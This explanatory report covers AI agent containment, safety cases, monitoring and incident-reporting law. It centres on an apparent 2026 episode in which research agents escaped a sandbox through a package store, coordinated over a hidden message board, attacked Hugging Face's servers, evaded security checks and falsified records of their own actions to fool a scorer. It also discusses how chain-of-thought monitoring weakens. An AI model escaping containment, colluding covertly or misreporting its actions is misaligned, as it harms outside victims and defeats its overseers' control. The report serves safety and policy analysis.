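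Releasing an agent to a few users first limits the damage from a flaw that testing missed. Suppose a flaw causes harm about once in every 10,000 days of use. A trial with 1,000 users for 30 days would produce about three cases, whereas a launch to 10 million users would produce about 1,000 on the first day. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google similarly gave its Gemini 4 Argon model only to a limited group at first. But a small release can miss behaviour that appears only when many agents interact. For example, the message board in OpenAI's tests might never have formed among three agents.

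Developers can also test an agent beyond the limits they set for customers, for instance by testing it on tasks of up to ten hours and letting customers run it for two. In July, OpenAI gave some of the agents it tested far larger reasoning budgets than its products allow. This may have made the products safer, but it also made the test more dangerous than ordinary use and increased the need for containment.

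With any of these methods, a developer still has to list what needs protecting and how an agent could reach it. But a list of bank accounts, files and network connections is much shorter than a list of everything an agent might do. It can still have gaps, as OpenAI learned when a store of software packages became a route to the internet.

### A coding agent and a shop's database

An online shop that takes 1,200 orders a day asks a coding agent to fix a fault in its ordering system. The agent's login works on both a test copy of the shop's database and the live database, which holds customers' orders. After several failed repairs, the agent wrongly concludes that the live database is damaged and tries to delete it so that it can build a new one.

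| Limit | What happens | Does it contain the loss whatever the agent decides? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction not to delete live data | The agent may or may not follow it | No |
| A second AI model that reviews risky commands | It probably blocks the deletion but could misjudge it | No, though it lowers the risk |
| A person who must approve deletions | The command waits for an answer | Only if the person understands the request |
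| A login that works only on the test copy | The shop loses a copy it can replace | Yes |
| Read-only access to the live database | The database refuses the command | Yes |
| A seven-day delay before any deletion becomes final | The shop goes offline until staff restore the data | Yes, apart from the interruption |
| An hourly backup that the agent cannot reach | Staff restore the latest copy | Mostly, since the shop loses at most about 50 orders |

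The shop could have set up any of the last four limits without predicting that an agent would mistake a fault for a damaged database. These limits work only if the agent cannot change them, so the shop has to control permissions and backups from an account the agent cannot use.

Each limit also covers only some kinds of harm. An agent with read-only access could still send customers' addresses to the wrong place. Limiting the agent to a test copy with invented customers would prevent this. If the agent writes code that undercharges every customer by 1%, and staff install it, the backups will contain the wrong charges too. Trying the new code on 1% of orders, or 12 a day, would keep that loss small while someone checked the totals.

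### What a safety case can show

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides a main claim into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. The shop's main claim might be that its agent cannot destroy more than an hour of orders. The smaller claims would be that the shop backs up its orders every hour, that the agent cannot reach the backups, and that staff can restore them. The evidence would include the access settings and a record of a successful test restore.

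This argument covers unknown behaviour because it depends on the backups, not on what the agent does. A safety case based on the claim that a model is unable or unlikely to do harm is weaker, because its evidence comes mostly from tests. Tests can miss rare behaviour, and some models can recognise when they are being tested.

Even a good argument about limits can leave out a route to harm, because reviewers can find gaps in a list of hazards but cannot prove that none remain. For example, a safety case for OpenAI's sandbox might have claimed that agents could not reach the internet because they had no direct connection. A careful reviewer would have asked what the package store could reach, but might still have missed unknown flaws in the store.

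Small doubts also add up. If a case depends on five independent claims and its authors are 95% sure of each, they should be only about 77% sure that all five are true.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" but acknowledges that they are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of ability brings new complexity. Evidence about an older model may be of little use in assessing the abilities that make its successor dangerous. OpenAI nevertheless wants developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, even if the model is never released.

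Hilton, Buhl and colleagues write in *Safety Cases* that a safety case can help show decision-makers that a system is safe, though questions about the method remain open. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage companies to produce and share safety cases. Sharing matters because the company that writes the case usually wants to release the model.

A safety case is also more useful if it states in advance what would invalidate it. If OpenAI had relied on a case that assumed the package store was secure, the administrator-level break-in that staff found on 5 July would have invalidated that case. OpenAI would then have needed a new argument before restarting the tests on 7 July.

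### OpenAI's plan after July

OpenAI's plan has four parts: security, monitoring, alignment and incident response.

OpenAI now bars high-risk research work from direct or indirect internet access. It runs the work inside virtual machines, which are simulated computers separated from the real one, and adds two separate layers of network controls. Three independent barriers that each fail once in 100 attempts would all fail together once in a million attempts. But if a single flaw has a 1 in 1,000 chance of opening all three, the overall risk is also about 1 in 1,000, so the independence of the barriers matters more than their number.

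OpenAI then used its strongest models to attack the new defences. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* reports that the models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between isolated tasks. It is much better to discover such flaws in a deliberate exercise than during another attack. The results also support the view of Ajeya Cotra, who helped investigate the July attack for METR. She told Axios, in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, that relying only on secure test environments is a "losing battle". She argued that agents will keep looking for holes if they keep the same motivations and become more capable.

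The monitoring part extends automated checks of models' written reasoning and actions to training and testing. Before July, these checks focused on OpenAI's internal use of coding agents. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of finding a problem. If staff cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the work. On 27 June, by contrast, on-call staff let the test continue after an alert led them to the message board.

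OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI reached this conclusion after learning what the agents had done. An earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

OpenAI has since made it easier to stop its AI workloads. Its *Safety* page lists Control Room, a system introduced on 9 November for tracking and stopping them. Research models should stop producing output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop, and work should stop automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). Most of the delay in stopping a model now comes from detecting a problem and deciding whether it is real.

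OpenAI is training models to avoid harming outsiders and to resist unverified messages from other agents, and is adding automated graders to discourage misaligned behaviour during training. The graders may help, but a model could learn to behave well only when it predicts that it will be graded. OpenAI also plans to test models it never intends to release and to search for kinds of misbehaviour its existing tests do not cover. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* accompanied six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months, which could help other developers add to their own lists of such behaviour.

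The incident response part most directly addresses the failure to pass on warnings before the July restart. OpenAI is defining which behaviours staff must report to more senior people, which teams must take part and who can stop a test. This takes little work compared with rebuilding a sandbox, but it works only if the people who can stop a test are willing to halt valuable research.

### A hundredfold reduction

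After the attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises outside infrastructure while attempting ExploitGym. Preliminary experiments found that this behaviour could become more than 100 times less frequent under the settings OpenAI uses in its products. These include a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions, and a harness, the software that connects it to its tools. If further experiments confirm the result, ordinary instructions and software can prevent much of this behaviour.

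But the result does not establish a bound, because OpenAI says the tendency "can" fall by this much and gives the ratio without the underlying rates. Its technical report also names the ChatGPT harness in one place and the Codex harness in another, so it is unclear exactly which settings produced the reduction. The comparison was with the lighter, more generic instructions OpenAI uses for research models. It covered behaviour OpenAI already knew about, so it does not show that product settings reduce other unexpected behaviour by a similar amount.

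A large reduction can also leave many cases. If 10% of 20,000 agents would attack outside systems under research settings, a hundredfold reduction would still leave 20 that would. In July, one agent could pass stolen login details to hundreds of others.

OpenAI also tested its auto-review system, in which a second model checks actions that need special permission before the agent carries them out. The system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each July run that OpenAI tested. A reviewer that can block an action is more useful than one that only reports it, because an agent can delete a database in seconds. But the system would still have missed some dangerous actions, so a company also needs limits that do not depend on a model's judgement.

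### Monitoring and its limits

Reading a model's reasoning can reveal a dangerous plan before the model acts, if the model writes the plan down. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle* (2026) examined whether models can solve problems without written reasoning and whether they can control what they write, since either ability could make this monitoring less reliable. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at reasoning without writing it down. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase their control over what they wrote. The researchers call these two abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but conclude that more intelligent models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion about frontier models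 in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026).

This also weakens safety cases, because OpenAI treats the ability to monitor a model as a core part of them. Developers can also monitor a model's actions or its internal activations. OpenAI's newer system checks activations at every word or word fragment, which could catch behaviour that the written reasoning does not mention. But developers still have to decide what counts as suspicious, and a new kind of misbehaviour may not resemble anything the monitor has learned to detect.

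A monitor can also raise far more false alarms than real ones when dangerous runs are rare. If 100 of every million runs are dangerous, a monitor that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless runs will raise about 1,100 alerts per million runs, of which only 99 are real. Pausing work for every alert will interrupt a lot of harmless research, but staff who get used to false alarms may dismiss a real one.

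### What the limits cost

OpenAI's new monitoring increases the computing needed for the work it covers by about 20% (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). A developer with a fixed supply of chips can therefore do about a sixth less of that work. OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release and put its largest planned run on hold. Anthropic said it saw no need to slow down.

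Restricting an agent's access makes it less useful to customers. A coding agent with read-only access cannot repair a shop's live database overnight, and one that works offline cannot look up new documentation. The shop could let the agent make small, reversible repairs by itself and require approval for anything larger. It would still lose some convenience, but much less than if it banned the agent from the live system or had a person check every command.

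A developer that accepts these costs alone may also fall behind less careful competitors. Google says some safeguards protect society much less if other companies do not adopt them. Cotra told Axios that developers need common rules, enforced "uniformly and fairly". Without them, a company under commercial pressure has a reason to give its agents more permissions and spend less on monitoring, especially if it has not yet had an incident.

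## What do regulators require, and who investigates?

Governments have begun to write the kind of common rules Cotra wants. The European Union, California and New York have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to look for dangers and report serious incidents. But many of these duties apply only if the risk was foreseeable, if the company has released the model, or if the harm is very large. An incident in which an agent surprises its developer during a private test may meet none of these conditions.

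### Foreseeable risks from adaptive systems

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on AI. According to the notes to its *Article 55*, an AI system operates with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The Act therefore covers systems whose behaviour may change after their provider (the company that develops and markets them) has finished testing.

For high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, the European Commission's *Article 9* gives the current rule on managing risk. The provider must:

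1. identify the "known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" of using the system as intended;
2. estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse;
3. evaluate any other risks that appear in data gathered after release;
4. adopt measures against the known and foreseeable risks.

Suppose a provider checks its recruitment software for bias against women and finds none. After release, the provider learns from the data that the software marks down people who apply at night, many of whom work shifts. Nobody had thought of this risk, so the provider had no duty to prevent it. The next review has to address it, but some applicants have already missed out on jobs. The gap in the rules is therefore mostly a delay in dealing with unforeseen risks. That delay is tolerable for a fault that does a little harm at a time, but not for one that could cause a disaster the first time it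 appears.

Testing has a similar weakness, because providers test against measures they chose beforehand. Other parts of the Act depend less on foresight. Article 14, for instance, requires providers to build high-risk systems so that a person can interrupt them, which helps against any dangerous behaviour that the person notices in time.

A provider's intentions can also keep a system out of the high-risk category. AI software in a product may be high-risk if it is a safety component. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that software intended solely for "performance optimisation" has no safety function. The designers in Calo's garage story intended their software only to save fuel, so they could argue that it was not a safety component, even though it killed a family. Separate legislation sets most of the rules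 for cars, but the maker of a home generator could use the same argument.

### What applies now

The July regulation postponed the rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products.

Under the European Commission's *Article 73*, providers will have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Each provider will investigate its own system and must tell the authorities before altering it in a way that might affect a later inquiry into the causes.

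The duties for the most powerful general-purpose models already apply, and the law firm Steptoe notes that the July regulation did not delay them. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must test them, including by attacking them, reduce the systemic risks they find, keep the models secure, and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, the law presumes that a model is powerful enough to belong to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules.

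The Act defines systemic risk partly by "reasonably foreseeable" negative effects, but the duty to report a serious incident has no such condition. A provider must therefore report a serious incident even if it was unexpected.

### Was the research model on the market?

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that the European duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* adds that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use for research and development before placing them on the market. This exclusion lets companies experiment without regulatory paperwork, which made sense when an unreleased model could hardly harm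 anyone outside the company.

OpenAI may still have had to report the attack. A few of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and if that model was already on the European market, its part in the attack was reportable. It would have been hard to report Sol's part without describing the rest of the attack. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that the attack was reportable but that future incidents may not be. It would be much harder to show that an identical attack by research models alone had to be reported.

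Regulators could also argue that heavy internal use counts as placing a model on the market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes an exemption for models that a company builds into its own systems for purely internal purposes, but the exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. The argument would be fairly strong for an unreleased model that writes the code for a company's products. It is weaker for the July attack because the agents were taking a test, and testing an unreleased model is an ordinary part of research.

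It is also unclear how serious an incident must be to require a report. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Stolen login details and private code do not fit easily into any of these categories. The voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025), which OpenAI has signed, is more specific and allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to the attack, so under the Code the report was due by 25 July.

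OpenAI has handled other incidents inconsistently. It filed a report after its agents took over a disused German wiki and used it to send one another messages. The incident happened in the spring, but the European Commission would not disclose when OpenAI filed the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on a separate security incident, known as "RubyGems" (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*).

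In October the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information about the summer's incidents, after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews article, reports that legal experts dispute whether the AI Act applies. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle that question authoritatively, whatever the Commission decides.

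### California's critical safety incidents

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, does not require a model to be on the market before its developer must report an incident. It covers any general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, including models that only the developer's staff use. Its limits come from its definition of a "critical safety incident", which must be one of the following:

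- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

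A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain type, such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. If a model caused $2 billion of damage in a way nobody could have foreseen, and nobody was hurt, its developer could argue that the risk was not "foreseeable", so no catastrophic risk had materialised and it had nothing to report.

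A developer must normally report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

Soon after OpenAI disclosed the July attack, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied this definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. Nobody was hurt and the financial loss was limited, so only the part about deception could apply. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but it was not yet known whether they had tried to hide this. ExploitGym tested hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably did not apply. The hardest condition to meet was a material increase in catastrophic risk, because the attack fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. Arnold and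 Llerena concluded that OpenAI might not have had to report the attack.

Evidence published since then strengthens the case for a report. The outside investigators found that agents at both companies had evaded automated security checks, and that some had falsified records of their own actions. The agents were usually trying to deceive an automated scorer, but SB 53 does not require the target of the deception to be a person. They had also evaded their developer's control and carried out an unsupervised cyberattack, both of which SB 53 lists as routes to catastrophe. OpenAI could still argue that the agents were pursuing high scores and came nowhere near causing a disaster.

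Arnold and Llerena's main criticism is that a developer may need a full investigation to find out whether it must report an incident, even though the report is supposed to prompt the investigation. They would require a report when an incident was unexpected, revealed advanced abilities in an area such as hacking, or exposed a security failure. Developers would have to file many more reports, but each could be short, and they could submit the less urgent ones periodically.

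SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries could reveal a danger before an incident, but only if the developer has assessed the model well. OpenAI had underestimated its research model's abilities, so a summary of its assessment would probably have repeated the mistake. Arnold and Llerena warn that developers may do fewer or weaker assessments if they have to report the results and the law sets no minimum standard.

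### New York's shorter deadline

New York's RAISE Act copies California's definition of a critical safety incident. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk, and applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California's law protects employees who report dangers, while New York's requires large developers to register with the state.

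For a developer surprised by its system's behaviour, the biggest difference between reporting rules is when the reporting period begins. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, a developer must report within 72 hours of concluding that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning enough facts to support a reasonable belief that one has. It therefore can't gain time by delaying a conclusion that its own evidence supports.

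The table shows how each rule applies to the attack on Hugging Face. The deadlines run from 20 July, when OpenAI traced the attack to its agents.

| Rule | In force in July 2026? | Does it cover the research model? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rule for high-risk systems | No | Probably not, since OpenAI had not marketed it | Not applicable |
| EU rule for models with systemic risk | Yes, but without fines until August | Disputed | "Without undue delay", or 25 July under the voluntary code |
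| California's SB 53 | Yes | Yes, if the attack counts as a critical safety incident | 4 August |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | Yes, if it has a link to New York and the attack counts | 23 July |

OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly on 21 July, before any of these deadlines. An earlier report would have been more useful. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using a message board to move around OpenAI's network. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline would have been 12 July, the day after agents took control of Hugging Face's machines. New York's 72-hour deadline would have been 30 June, a week before OpenAI restarted its tests. But nobody outside the company had been harmed by 27 June, so the duty to report would have been even more doubtful than it was in July.

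### METR's proposal

Incident reports can be very short. California asks for the date, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, the reasons the incident qualifies for reporting, and whether it involved internal use. A report could meet these requirements without explaining why agents attacked a stranger's servers.

After the attack, METR proposed that AI companies systematically record cases in which agents act against the intentions of their users or developers, and investigate the worst ones in depth, with outside researchers leading or at least reviewing the investigations. According to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*, investigators would ask which models took part, what safeguards were running, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something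 worse in slightly different conditions. Investigators would also examine the causes, including whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and ask whether the developer's planned remedy would work.

To answer these questions, investigators would need enough access to run the models themselves, recreate the situation, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR accepts that a full investigation could take months, and suggests publishing the basic facts sooner.

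The investigation at OpenAI fell well short of this. Wijk and colleagues could not run the research model or study its training, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* adds that the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems was outside the investigation's scope. Critics objected to calling the work independent when OpenAI had set its terms and could refuse to invite the investigators again. In OpenAI's defence, it let them return twice when their first visit did not produce enough data, and it had no obligation to let them in at all. The investigators were open about these limits, which makes their findings easier to trust, though the findings remain incomplete.

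### What air-accident investigators can do

Some critics want a body like the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes. The board is independent of the airlines and the aviation regulator, can subpoena evidence, and publishes its own conclusions. Airlines can't restrict the period it examines. It invites manufacturers and airlines to contribute engineers, because they know the aircraft best, but it excludes their lawyers and determines the probable cause itself.

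Airliners must also carry flight recorders, which collect evidence before anyone knows it will be needed. Under international rules, the sole purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents, not to assign blame. US law supports this by barring the NTSB's conclusions from lawsuits over damages, although the parties can use the facts its investigators collect. A similar compromise could suit AI, because OpenAI's staff are unlikely to speak freely while California is suing the company, but victims still need evidence to prove negligence.

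Unlike the NTSB, which cannot fly a crashed aircraft again, AI investigators could rerun part of an incident. Anthropic's researchers did this by restarting their models partway through one and changing the evidence the models saw. This is possible only if the company preserves the model and its environment. OpenAI erased the agents' first message board when it rebuilt Artifactory in July. A duty to preserve such evidence would be an easy first step. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, would go further and make companies publish records of what their engineers asked for and what the agents did, though such records could expose private data and teach attackers new methods.

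Finding the cause of an accident takes months, so someone also needs the power to stop dangerous work before the cause is known. In aviation, for example, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018. The investigation was still going on when another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, and regulators grounded the aircraft worldwide only after the second crash.

### Weapons that nobody can predict

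The AI Act does not apply to AI used only for military purposes. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has proposed prohibiting weapons on the grounds of unpredictability itself.

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human decision. The person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit or when, so every autonomous weapon is somewhat unpredictable. In its 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the ICRC called for a ban on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Suppose a missile searches an empty stretch of sea for enemy radar for 20 minutes. Its commander cannot tell which radar it will strike but can establish that no civilians are nearby. If a drone instead flies over a city and keeps learning what counts as a target, its commander cannot establish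 that civilians are safe from it.

The ICRC's reason is that the laws of war require armies to direct attacks at military targets and limit the effects on civilians, and a commander who cannot foresee a weapon's effects cannot do this. Sparrow worried instead that nobody would be responsible for the deaths, but the ICRC's reason applies even if everyone agrees that the commander is to blame.

The ICRC also recommends banning autonomous weapons that target people, and restricting the rest by limiting their targets, where and how long they operate, and the scale of their use. These restrictions would limit the harm a weapon could do even if nobody could predict its behaviour.

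Governments that oppose new rules argue that existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons. It does, but it leaves each army to decide whether its own software is predictable enough. A better objection is that a weapon can be reliable even if nobody can explain its decisions. If such a weapon hit the wrong target once in 1,000 attacks and human operators did so once in 100, banning it could lead to more civilian deaths. The ICRC's supporters can answer that an error rate measured in tests holds only in similar conditions, and that an enemy will try to create different ones. A ban would also be hard to enforce, because a software update could turn a permitted weapon into a prohibited one without changing anything an inspector could see.

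Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at UN meetings in Geneva for more than a decade, and in November 2026 they decided to start developing rules. They still disagree about whether the rules should be legally binding, which the United States and Russia have both resisted. If the rules include the ICRC's ban, the drafters will have to define how much predictability is enough.
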